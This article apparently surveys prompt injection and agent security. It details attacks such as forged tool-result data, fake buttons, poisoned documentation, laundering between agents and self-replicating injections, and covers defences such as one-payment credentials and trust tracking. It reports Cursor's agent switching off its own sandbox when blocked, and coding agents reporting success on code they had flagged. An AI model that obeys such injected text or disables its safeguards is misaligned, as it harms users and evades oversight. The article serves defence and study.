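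Help Net Security describes two cases from Noma's research. In ForcedLeak, text injected through a public sales enquiry form stayed in a company's Salesforce customer database until an employee asked Salesforce's agent to process the enquiry. The agent then looked up sensitive records and sent them out. In ContextCrush, a programmer asked the coding assistant Cursor for help, and it consulted a poisoned library of software documentation. The library contained hidden instructions to read local files and copy them into a GitHub issue that the attacker controlled. The programmer saw what looked like normal assistance. Noma counts both as real incidents, but the article names no customer who lost data in either.

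In both cases, the trace shows a lookup in a source the company had chosen to use, so an alert that fires only when an agent visits an unfamiliar website would have missed them.

### False data that contains no instruction

In most of the attacks described so far, the model follows an attacker's instruction. Choi, Kim and colleagues showed in July 2026, in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, that an attack can work without one. In agent data injection, the model keeps working on the user's task but relies on facts the attacker has forged.

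The attack exploits the way tools package their results. When a mail tool returns a message, the mail system supplies the sender's address, and whoever wrote the message supplies the subject and body. Choi and colleagues call the fields that the tool generates trusted data, and anything an outsider can write untrusted data. In the context, only delimiters separate the two, such as quotation marks around a field, braces around a message, and markers around each tool call and its result.

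If the body of an email contains a quotation mark, the mail tool adds a backslash to show that the mark belongs to the body. The backslash is enough for a parser, but a language model infers delimiters from how the text looks, much as it infers roles. If the body contains text that looks like the end of one message and the start of another, the model may treat it as two messages, the second from whatever sender the attacker chose.

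A little notation makes the difference from ordinary prompt injection exact. Let I be the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text. The attacker can only ever add A to U. An instruction injection succeeds when

LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)

which means that the model produces nearly the same output as if the attacker had written part of the instructions. Agent data injection succeeds when

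LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

so the output is nearly what it would be if the attacker had written part of the trusted data. A defence that stops A from acting as part of I may do nothing to stop it from acting as part of T.

Suppose an employee tells the expenses assistant to pay all invoices that the finance director has approved. A supplier sends a single email whose body imitates the end of that email and the start of another, in which the director approves the supplier's invoice. The assistant requests the payment, as the employee asked, and its explanation will sound sensible. Someone reviewing the trace can detect the forgery only by running the saved mail result through a proper parser, which will find one message from the supplier and none from the director.

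This also explains why the usual filters miss the attack. A filter that looks for commands finds none, because the forged text contains only a sender, a date and a sentence of approval. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the classifier Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of 935 instruction injections and none of 108 data injections. Checking the agent's actions against the user's request doesn't help much either, because the actions match the request. AlignmentCheck, a tool that does this, allowed 94 of the 108 attacks. It referred the other 14 to a person, but its stated reason was correct in only one of them.

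Choi and colleagues built three attacks on real products:

- **Clicking the wrong button.** Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the browser agent Nanobrowser number the elements of a web page so that the model can choose one to click. A product review described a fake button for reading more, with the number of the real "Buy Now" button. The model chose the fake button, and the harness looked up the number and clicked "Buy Now".
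- **Forging an author.** Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are coding agents. The user told the agent to apply a fix from a project's maintainer. A stranger's comment on GitHub imitated a second comment from a maintainer, and the agent ran the command in it on the user's computer.
- **Forging a completed check.** The same three coding agents reviewed code that an outsider had submitted. The written description of the code contained a fake record of the agent fetching the code and finding it harmless. The agents reviewed the fake, skipped the real fetch and merged the malicious code.

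In the last attack, the harness's own list of executed calls contains no fetch of the code, although the model's reasoning refers to one. A harness could refuse to merge code unless the fetch is on that list. In the button attack, the recorded click includes the number assigned to "Buy Now", so a log that translates numbers into button names would expose the attack.

Asking the user for approval did not stop these attacks. Claude in Chrome asked before clicking but did not say which element it was about to click. The coding agents displayed their reasoning, in which they told the user that a maintainer had recommended the fix. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted the button attack because it gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't predict.

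The researchers also tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google outside an agent, asking them questions about a tool's output, such as who wrote the first comment. The attacks succeeded in 31.3 to 43.3 percent of cases with data in JSON, a common format for tool results, and in 33.3 to 100 percent with web page elements. On GPT-5.2, JSON attacks still succeeded 38.8 percent of the time when the fake punctuation was wrong, with dollar signs in place of quotation marks. Leaving the forged record incomplete weakened the attacks more, with only 11.8 to 20 percent succeeding. This suggests that the models respond to the overall shape of a record and depend little on individual characters, which makes it hard to remove the dangerous ones. When the researchers tried that with JSON, the attack success rate fell to 3 percent or less, but accuracy on harmless questions dropped from over 80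 percent to around 70, because web addresses and file paths use the same characters.

To test full agents, Choi and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work such as email and banking, and ran it with GPT-5.2. Without an added defence, existing instruction injections succeeded in 0.2 percent of attempts and data injections in 49.1 percent. The table shows the results of the data injections against each defence.

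| Defence | What it does | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for injections | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Compares actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans first, then has separate agents carry out the steps | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds an unpredictable suffix to each field's name | 28.7% |
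| CaMeL without policies | Has a model with no tools read the outside text | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal mode | Also tracks where data came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls and their parameters by policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | Also tracks indirect influence between data | 0% |

Only CaMeL's strict mode stopped every attack, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5 percent to 36.5 percent. With random field names, the agent still completed 83.3 percent. This defence failed mainly when the agent had to process a whole list, for example to add up all transactions. The expenses assistant would have the same weakness if it totalled a list of receipts that included a forged one. The score for CaMeL's normal mode might be too low, because the researchers found a bug that made the system lose track of where some data came from.

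The 0.2 percent is for well-known attacks, so it doesn't show that instruction injection is a solved problem. The attacker has to know how the agent formats its data, which is easy for open-source tools or software that runs on the attacker's own computer, and harder for formats that exist only on a company's servers. However, Choi told The Hacker News that the team had extracted those formats from GPT, Claude and Gemini models too, so developers shouldn't rely on keeping them secret. He also said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack was valid, but that he knew of no released or planned fix.

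### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Researchers have looked for injections on the public web by searching archived pages for typical phrases, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, and then removing false matches. In a study published in April 2026, Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Google used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and people then reviewed the results. The number of malicious injections it found rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026.

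Google did not publish the counts behind that percentage, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Most of the injections it described were harmless or self-serving: pranks, guidance for AI summaries, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but Google thought they were crude and looked like individual experiments.

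Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of the same archive and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Website operators had placed 80.6 percent of the injections, and people who posted things like job advertisements had placed 17.6 percent. Only 1.8 percent were in comments and similar contributions from users, although agent developers often worry about a stranger's comment on an otherwise honest site.

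The aims were also mostly mundane. In the full collection, which includes injections found through two other search services, the most common template was a request for random numbers. More than 4,000 injections were meant to protect personal information or copyright, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets. When the researchers tested a sample on commercial models such as GPT, the models followed the injection in 5 of 800 trials. But the task was only to summarise a page, so the result is weak evidence of how an agent with a mailbox and a payment tool would behave. In six trials across all the models tested, the model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

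Some of the attempts would be serious if they worked. Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint searched live websites for similar phrases and, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes one page with complete directions for a 5,000-dollar PayPal transfer and another with a command to delete what seems to be a backup directory. Others look like jokes, including one that asks for a poem about corn. Sewani thinks the repeated wording on several sites points to organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse, with 54 templates accounting for 95 percent of injections, but people copying a familiar joke would produce the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

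Between July and October 2026, Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components, including MCP servers, agent skills and packages from two large code libraries. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 22 percent of the MCP servers and 26 percent of the skills that Ox flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 44 percent of the flagged skills contained instructions to send data out. The article doesn't say how many components Ox flagged, so these figures can't be used to estimate how common the problems are among all components. None of the flagged skills ran malicious code on installation, so a scanner that looks only for such code would have missed them.

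Several of these authors have a commercial interest in the subject. Forcepoint tells readers that its product blocks the pages Sewani found, and Ox, Snyk and Noma all sell security products. Google sells the Gemini models that it says it is protecting. This is a reason to rely more on their counts and examples than on their descriptions of the danger, though it doesn't make their findings wrong. Khodayari and colleagues are academic and independent researchers, and their account is the least dramatic among the web studies.

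None of these studies documents a victim. They show that people plant injections and, in some cases, what those injections were meant to do. To prove harm, an investigator would need a trace in which the injected text enters an agent's context and a damaging action follows. The closest case in Help Net Security's account of Noma's work is an attack on Amazon's Q coding extension, in which a malicious GitHub contribution contained instructions for the agent to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. The article does not report that any data was destroyed.

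The studies could also have missed successful attacks. Common Crawl doesn't cover private mailboxes, agents' memories or most social media, and a website can show AI agents a different page from the one it shows a crawler. *Fooling AI Agents*, a report from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, includes disguised injections that a search for stock phrases could easily miss. Agent data injection is even harder to find this way because it doesn't need such phrases. The Hacker News said in July that nobody had publicly reported its use in a real attack, but the web scans would probably not have found such an attack.

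## Limiting the authority an injection can use

A company that can't be sure of keeping injections out of its agents can still limit what a successful injection can do. An attacker can use only the tools and credentials that the injected agent can reach, so the less the agent can reach, the less the attacker gains. Ideally, an agent would have exactly the authority its current task needs. One recent definition of privilege escalation starts from that ideal.

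### A formal definition of privilege escalation

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation as any action an agent takes beyond the minimum that the user's request needs. An action is either a tool call with particular arguments or a message to another agent. Θ (theta) is the set of all possible actions, and T_q is the smallest subset of Θ that fulfils a user's request q.

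While the system works on q, it passes through a series of states S_0, S_1 and so on, until no agent makes another call. In state S_i, each agent a produces a set of actions T_a, and 𝒯_i is the collection of those sets. If A is the set of agents and τ_a is a single action by agent a, privilege escalation has occurred when

∃ S_i, a ∈ A, τ_a ∈ T_a ∈ 𝒯_i : τ_a ∉ T_q

In words, there is some state in which some agent takes an action outside the minimal set.

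Suppose an employee asks the expenses assistant to pay a hotel's invoice for 420 dollars. T_q contains a mailbox search for the invoice, a message to the payments subagent, and a payment of 420 dollars to the hotel. Paying anyone else 420 dollars is outside T_q even though it uses the same tool, because an action includes its arguments. Forwarding the invoice to a stranger is also outside T_q, even though the company lets the assistant send mail.

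Nobody can write down T_q when the work begins. Ji and colleagues call the set "oracle-defined" and acknowledge that it is often unknown in advance. The assistant may have to open three emails before it finds the right invoice, and which three depends on what is in the mailbox. The oracle would also need information that the system doesn't have. If a forged email says that the finance director approved an invoice, the oracle would leave that payment out of T_q, but the company's software would treat the invoice as approved.

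The definition also counts harmless extra steps as privilege escalation, such as an assistant checking an exchange rate nobody asked about. Ji and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that agents exceed the minimal set only when hostile input prompts them to. They also assume that tools come from a trusted supplier, which excludes poisoned tool descriptions. Their enforcement system, SEAgent, applies rules to labelled agents and tools, so it doesn't have to work out T_q.

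Privilege escalation classically means that a party exceeds the rights it was granted. An ordinary Unix user, for example, might exploit a bug to read another user's files or take control of the whole machine. A confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, stays within its own rights, but the party steering it gains the use of those rights. Ji and colleagues give the example of an Android app that lacks permission to see the phone's location but gets the location through the system's settings app, which has that permission.

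The table applies these ideas to the expenses assistant.

| What happens | Does the assistant exceed its granted rights? | Who gains authority? | Is it escalation under Ji and colleagues' definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It repeats a mailbox search for no reason | No | Nobody | Yes |
| A supplier's email makes it request payment of the supplier's own invoice | No | The supplier | Yes |
| It finds an administrator's password in a file and logs in with it | Yes | The assistant, and anyone steering it | Yes |

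A conventional permission check stops only the last of these, and only if the system can distinguish the assistant from the administrator. To limit the damage in the second case, the company has to reduce the assistant's legitimate rights to little more than the current task needs.

### Fewer tools and narrower permissions

The simplest way to limit an agent's authority is to remove tools it doesn't need. The research subagent needs to fetch web pages but not to use the mailbox or the payment system, so the harness shouldn't give it tools for those. Leaving it a shell can undo the benefit, because a shell runs whatever commands it receives and can reach any file, credential or network connection open to the account it runs under.

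Developers can often narrow the tools that remain. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets software act on an account without knowing its password. The software holds an access token with permissions called scopes, such as permission to read mail. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that clients, the programs that connect agents to MCP servers, begin with a few low-risk scopes and request others when an operation first needs them. It warns developers against catch-all scopes and against bundling unrelated permissions to avoid later prompts. A thief can do more with a broad token, and the company may hesitate to revoke it because doing so stops every task that uses it.

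Permissions can still accumulate. If a server's first refusal doesn't specify a scope, the guidance tells the client to request every scope the server lists. When a client needs an additional scope, it should also request its earlier ones again so that it doesn't lose them. The expenses assistant might therefore start the week with permission to read receipts and finish it with every permission the server offers. A company can prevent this by discarding the token at the end of each task.

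### One credential for one payment

A scope usually covers a type of operation, such as making payments, without limiting the payee or the amount. An injection that uses the payments subagent's standing credential can cost the company up to 100,000 dollars a day, even if the employee only asked the subagent to pay a 420-dollar hotel bill.

Suppose the company takes away that credential. When an employee asks to pay the hotel, a separate service issues a credential that works once, for that invoice, for 420 dollars, and only to the hotel's account on file. An injection can now move at most 420 dollars, and only to the hotel. The single use is important because if the same credential worked 20 times, the company could lose 8,400 dollars.

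The limit also depends on where the details come from. If the main agent copies the payee and amount from an email into its request for a credential, the email's author has chosen both. The service should instead take the amount from a form that the employee fills in and the account number from supplier records that outsiders can't edit. The payment system has to check each payment against these details itself and refuse any that doesn't match. It must also reject the old standing credential, because one forgotten copy would bring back the 100,000-dollar risk.

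The company can still lose money. If ten credentials for 420 dollars each are waiting to be used, 4,200 dollars is at risk, and an employee who believes an inflated invoice will authorise the inflated amount. But the possible loss now depends on what employees have asked the system to pay, rather than on the most it could ever need to pay in a day.

### Whose identity the agent uses

The assistant can open documents using either the identity of the employee who asked or its own account. If it uses the employee's identity, it can't open files that the employee couldn't. However, it also gets all of the employee's other permissions, and the log records its actions under the employee's name. If the assistant has its own account, the company can see what it did and can switch it off without locking anyone out. But if that account serves the whole company, it needs access to everyone's files,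 and instructions injected through an email to one employee could lead the assistant to open another employee's files.

A safer design uses both identities. The agent signs in as itself, each request records which employee it is for, and the document system allows only what both the agent and the employee may do. If the employee can read every finance file and the agent can read only receipts, the agent gets only the receipts that this employee may see.

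The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose security guidance many organisations follow, began work on agent identity in February 2026 with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) drew on public comments on that draft to describe current practices that cause problems for agents, most of them old mistakes in identity management.

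Lending an agent a person's credentials can make it impossible to establish who made a payment or shared a medical record. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese account of NIST's post, also lists the problem of long-lived keys ending up unencrypted in settings files and logs, and says agents may find abandoned credentials and use them to extend their access. NIST suggests several standards, including Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that supports the detailed permissions needed to limit a credential to one payment, which ordinary scopes are less able to express.

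Booth (2026) followed on 27 October with ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have an identity that is distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

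The most useful principle against prompt injection is probably to keep an agent's permissions separate from its decisions. An injection can change what the agent decides, but it can't influence an access check that never reads the injected text. NIST says that stopping a confused deputy takes several of the ten principles together, and that existing standards don't yet fully meet all ten. For now, companies can use the principles as a design target but can't buy them as a product. NIST plans to demonstrate them in practice and publish a guide.

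### Tokens, consent and expiry in MCP

MCP already has detailed rules for some of this, although developers don't always have to use them. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification made authorisation optional. Under that specification, servers that communicate directly with a program on the same machine were to take credentials from their environment. When a server uses authorisation, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) ties each token to a single server. The client must name that server when it requests the token, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other.

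A server also must not pass the client's token on to another service. If the expenses assistant's currency converter needs data from a bank, it must get its own token from the bank. Without these rules, an attacker who compromised the converter could use the assistant's tokens elsewhere, and the bank's log might list the wrong party as the source of the requests.

The consent rules address a confused deputy problem that can arise before an agent does any work. Some MCP servers are proxies that connect many clients to an outside service under one shared ID. Once a user has approved that ID, the service may leave a cookie in the user's browser and skip the consent screen next time. An attacker can then register a malicious client with the proxy and send the user a link. When the user opens it, the service detects the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the attacker gains access to the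 user's account.

To prevent this, the proxy must record which clients each user has approved, and show its own consent page for a new client before contacting the service. The page must name the client, list the permissions it requests and show the address that will receive the tokens. The July 2026 version of the protocol discourages the automatic registration that this attack depends on, but proxies that still support it remain exposed.

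The specification recommends but doesn't require short-lived tokens, because they limit the damage from a leak. In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from attackers. Another option is DPoP, which makes a stolen token harder for a different party to use.

These measures are useful, but they mainly protect tokens from outsiders who steal or misdirect them. An injected agent is the token's rightful holder and can act immediately, so even a ten-minute token may allow 20 payments. The agent's requests go to the right server with a valid token and the user's earlier consent. Only a narrower credential or another check on the action itself would limit the loss.

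### How a public issue could lead to a published package

In February 2026, an attacker published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding assistant. The attack probably started with an agent that seemed to have few permissions. Cline had added it on 21 December 2025 to sort the issues people post on its public GitHub page. The agent was based on Claude and could run shell commands. It ran automatically whenever anyone opened an issue, with the issue's title in its context. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's account of the incident, the agent's GitHub permissions let it read the code and write to issues, but not change the code.

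However, the agent's job shared a cache of stored files with another job, which published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker who controlled the agent could plant altered files in the cache, wait for the nightly job to load them and steal that job's publishing tokens. The security researcher Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* that those tokens could also publish the version that ordinary users install, because Cline used the same publisher and package for both versions. Two of the three distribution services tied tokens to the publisher, and the third, the JavaScript package registry npm, tied them to the package.

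Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January and followed up on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February. When he tested it on a copy of the repository, the agent ran his planted command every time. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. But somebody deleted the wrong npm token, so the exposed one stayed active. Cline didn't notice because the management page it checked showed no active tokens. On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working credentials, and he forwarded the information to Cline. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked them all.

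At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, somebody used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Its only functional change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source program. Likhith (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reports that the company detected the release 14 minutes after publication. The release had about 4,000 downloads before Cline deprecated it roughly eight hours later. Rizwan says that OpenClaw was harmless and that nobody accessed user data, so the damage was small compared with what a publishing token could have allowed.

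Containing the incident took much more than removing the agent. Cline released a clean version, revoked the correct token and audited every release since 21 December on four distribution channels. For npm, it compared the packages with the source code file by file. Users who had installed version 2.3.0 had to update Cline and remove OpenClaw themselves. Cline also stopped using the cache in jobs with publishing credentials and gave up long-lived npm tokens. When it replaces a credential, it now tests whether the old one still works.

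The start of the chain is less certain than the end. Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, which suggested that someone had tampered with the cache. He considered the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but he wasn't sure that the attacker had used it. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have used the agent but doesn't identify an issue used to do so.

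Khan's tests and Cline's account point to the same weakness, and several ordinary limits would have closed the route. The agent could have run without a shell, which it didn't need to sort issues. A separate publisher and package for the nightly version would have stopped its tokens from publishing the main version. A token that expired within a day of the disclosure would have been useless by 17 February. Reviewing only the agent's GitHub permissions would have missed the danger, because the route to the tokens went through storage the agent shared with a more powerful job.

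### Asking a person

A person should approve risky actions, but approval is only useful if they can see what they are approving. MCP's guidance requires a client to show the full command, with every argument, before installing a local server through a one-click setup. The client must also warn that the command executes code on the user's computer, and let the user refuse. For a payment, the prompt should show the payee, account number, amount and invoice. It should also warn the employee if the account number came from an email or differs from the one on file.

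The harness should build this prompt from the actual tool call, because a summary written by the model can be wrong in the same way as its decision. For example, coding agents told users that a maintainer had recommended a stranger's fix. The employee also needs a way to check the details, since seeing an unfamiliar account number is of little use to someone who can't look up the right one.

Even clear approval prompts stop working if there are too many. According to @IT, NIST warns that people who receive constant requests may approve them by reflex, much as they do with repeated login confirmations. Reflexive approval can also make it harder to establish responsibility afterwards, because the log shows that a person agreed to something they may never have read. NIST's post describes an alternative in which a person approves a "flight plan" in advance and the system stops the agent if it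 leaves the plan. The plan is in effect a person's estimate of T_q. It will sometimes be too narrow, so the agent will have to stop and ask. But if the person writes the plan before the agent reads any outside text, an injection can't influence what the plan allows.

Approval steps in coding assistants can be weak. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code* describes how the security firm Forever Security hid a command for Cursor's agent behind a harmless-looking button on a web page. The agent asked to run the command, and the user could approve it with one keypress. When Cursor's sandbox, which restricts what commands can do, blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack didn't work every time, and Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October 2026. But an agent that can switch off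 its own restrictions has more authority than its developers probably intended, regardless of its prompts.

The other example led to a dispute about what users agree to when they trust a project. Forever found that in Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a malicious project could read files anywhere on a developer's computer, including login keys, after the developer clicked a link from the assistant. Microsoft and Anthropic rejected Forever's reports because developers first see a prompt asking whether they trust the project folder. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, replied that the prompt offers no protection because the tools are unusable without that trust, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'".

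Weizman has no count to support "everyone". A question about one folder is a poor way to get consent for access to the whole disk, although the companies' position makes some sense, since developers often run a project's code as soon as they trust it. The companies' position also wasn't entirely consistent. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic rejected Forever's report of 23 July but accepted one that Noma Security filed a day later. Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October.

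Approvals can also become standing permissions when software saves a decision and applies it to later requests that the person never sees. To avoid this, a system can make each approval produce a credential that works only for that action. In the expenses assistant, the employee would confirm the hotel, the account on file and the 420 dollars, and the service would then issue the one-payment credential. The assistant could search the mailbox for receipts without a prompt, so the employee would have fewer to read. If the payments subagent later followed an injected instruction to pay someone else, the payment system would reject the payment without asking the employee again.

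## Securing messages and delegation between agents

A credential valid for only one payment limits what the payments subagent can do with an injected instruction, but the instruction can still reach it. The subagent never opens the mailbox, so the instruction can reach it only through the main agent. When one agent passes work to another, its output becomes the other's input, so every link between agents is a trust boundary, even if the same company built both.

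Text often gains trust when one agent passes it to another. In the main agent's context, a supplier's email is a tool result. If the main agent writes a task based on that email, the harness may deliver the task to the subagent as a user message, which carries more weight. The supplier has no more authority than before, but the subagent now receives the supplier's request as an instruction from the main agent. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, compare this to laundering, because an outsider's request ends up looking like the trusted output of a trusted agent.

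### A planted email on its way to a payment

Suppose the company has adopted neither the payment form nor the one-payment credential, so the main agent can request payments in free text and the payments subagent holds a standing credential. An employee asks the assistant to settle this week's hotel bills. A stranger posing as a hotel the company uses has sent an email to the mailbox with a bill for 4,800 dollars and a new account number.

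| Step | What happens | A check that could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The email enters the main agent's context | The harness marks it as outside text and blocks payment requests while it is there |
| 2 | The main agent writes a task for the payments subagent | The harness accepts only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount, with no free text or account number |
| 3 | The harness delivers the task | It attaches the origin of each detail and holds any task whose details come from an email |
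| 4 | The subagent calls the payment tool | The payment system compares the payee, account and amount with supplier records and the employee's approval |
| 5 | The subagent reports success | The employee gets a notice built from the payment record, which shows the new account |

The check at step 1 is too strict for this assistant, because genuine bills also arrive by email. The form at step 2 blocks the new account number but not an inflated amount. Holding the task at step 3 helps only if someone verifies the details. Step 4 is the strongest check because it works regardless of what the agents have concluded. By step 5 the money has been sent, though the company may be able to recall it.

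The payments subagent receives only a short, ordinary request to pay a hotel, while the suspicious parts of the email stay in the main agent's context. The table therefore doesn't rely on the subagent to detect anything wrong.

### How a weaker agent steers a stronger one

An agent can get around its own limits by asking an agent with more authority to act for it. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this in AIOS-AutoGen, a system whose agents broadcast messages to each other. A search agent from an outside developer had no access to the door locks, but it asked the other agents to unlock the front door, and the smart-lock agent did. The search agent was malicious from the start, but text planted in the content an honest search agent retrieves could cause the same attack.

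In their other example, which resembles the planted email, a user asks one agent to read a new text message, and the message leads that agent to ask a second agent, which manages the phone's settings, to remove an app. A check on the last step alone would allow the removal, because a trusted agent is using a tool it is allowed to use. Their SEAgent system records the path from the message through both agents to the tool, and blocks the removal because the path begins with unvetted outside content and ends in a consequential action. No attack in their benchmarks got past SEAgent, but it allows any path that its rules don't cover, so someone has to anticipate the dangerous ones.

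An agent can sometimes find a stronger helper that no developer connected it to. ServiceNow sells software for handling support tickets, and its Now Assist agents could discover and recruit each other by default. The Hacker News (2025) reported on tests of this feature by Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni. According to AppOmni, agents published to the same channel automatically joined the same team and became discoverable, often without the customer realising it.

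Costello set up two of ServiceNow's standard agents for an administrator. One categorised tickets, and the other could read and change records. He then planted text in a ticket of his own, using an account that could create tickets but not read other people's. When the administrator had the first agent process that ticket, it recruited the second, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into Costello's. In other tests, he got agents to make a user an administrator and to email records out of the company.

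ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. Its access rules also worked as written, since Costello's account could never open the restricted ticket directly. But the agents ran with the privileges of the administrator who started them. Limiting each request to actions that both the agent and its user are allowed to take would not have helped much here, because the administrator could read both tickets.

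ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. Costello agreed, calling it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". AppOmni recommends putting agents in separate teams, each with only the agents needed for one task, and requiring a person to supervise tools that change records or send mail. AppOmni also sells a monitoring product, but separate teams cost nothing extra and would have kept the ticket agent from reaching the record agent.

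### False reports that redirect a whole system

Agents also influence each other through status reports, such as a message that a file won't open. Many systems have an orchestrator, a central agent that reads these reports and decides which agent should work next. In Triedman and colleagues' attack, a web page or file contained text that looked like an error report. The agent that read it passed the error on to the orchestrator, which tried to solve the supposed problem and had another agent run the attacker's code.

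The researchers tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. AutoGen offered three ways of choosing the next agent, which made five setups. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, although Crew AI worked only with the OpenAI models. For each setup and model, the researchers tried two wordings of the user's request and three styles of error, and ran every combination ten times.

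A malicious web page got code to run in a reported average of 45 to 64 percent of attempts, depending on the setup. Simple means of the per-model results are about 49 to 77 percent, so the reported averages are only approximate. With GPT-4o-mini in one AutoGen setup, every attempt succeeded. Older injection templates, which give the agent orders instead of imitating an error, succeeded in 0 to 1 percent of attempts where the researchers tried them. When the page was only a screenshot, with no text for a filter to scan, AutoGen still ran the code in 27 to 36 percent of attempts.

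Refusals by individual agents did not reliably protect the system. In one run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some and a third agent ran it. In several other runs, the coding agent added a warning to the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code. A company that tested each agent separately might have concluded that the system was safe.

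These models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But orchestrators still need to know when a step has failed. A harness can make this safer by generating the status itself from the tool call's result code and treating any explanation found inside a file as part of the file's content. It should also prevent an error from expanding what the task is allowed to do. For example, if an employee asked only to read a receipt and the file fails to open, the harness should not allow an agent to run it.

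### How content loses its origin

The record of where content came from, its provenance, can be lost even when no attacker tries to remove it. Suppose the research subagent reads a hotel's website and reports that the hotel requires payment in advance. The main agent saves this in memory and, a month later, includes it in a task for the payments subagent. The report lists the research subagent as its author, and the memory note and the task list the main agent. All three records are correct, but none identifies the website, whose owner made the claim.

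*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that delegated content could lose the record of its origin and gain trust in all six coding-agent harnesses tested.

The remedy is a rule that copying must never raise content's level of trust. Summarising, storing and delegating all count as copying. Suppose the company gives outside text a trust level of 0, its own supplier records 1, and details that an employee enters directly 2. If an agent has inputs x₁ to xₙ in its context when it writes an output y, the rule is

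trust(y) ≤ min(trust(x₁), …, trust(xₙ))

So if the main agent writes a task after reading an employee's request at level 2 and a stranger's email at level 0, the task is at level 0. It stays at level 0 even if the agent rewrites it, saves it or sends it to a subagent.

The harness has to store a message's trust level outside the text, because a model could copy a false label as easily as a false claim. Permission checks must use this stored level and ignore the message's role, because the harness may have to deliver a delegated task as a user message for the subagent to act on it, even though the employee didn't write it.

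Content can still gain trust through an independent check. If an employee confirms an account number, or software finds the same number in the supplier records, the harness can raise that number's trust level while leaving the rest of the email at 0.

An agent that reads mail all day will soon produce almost nothing above level 0, which makes the rule awkward to apply. The company can reduce this problem by sending trusted details to their destination without passing them through the agent. An amount that goes straight from an employee's form to the payment system keeps its level of 2 because the main agent never rewrites it. Algorithms that track trust labels through a whole run can automate some of the record-keeping.

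Subagents should also start with as little of the main agent's context as possible. *When Child Inherits* (2026) models an injection as malicious content added to an agent's memory, which can then affect any agent that inherits the memory. A research subagent can look up hotel rates with only a city and two dates, so it doesn't need to inherit the emails the main agent read that morning.

### Instructions that copy themselves

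An injection can also contain an instruction to pass itself on. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) calls the spread of an injection from inside a system "prompt infection", and warns that agent-to-agent frameworks have no validation step that would make it easier to detect. The expenses assistant has only three agents, so an injection has few agents to spread to. The danger is greater if every employee has an assistant and the assistants read each other's mail.

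Morris II, an early study of this kind of attack, used email assistants that stored incoming messages and consulted them when writing new ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the study's updated results, which are based on 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. When the researchers passed an infected message along a chain of 20 steps, the attack still worked nearly every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64 percent of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro. This was a controlled experiment, and no such worm was spreading through public email.

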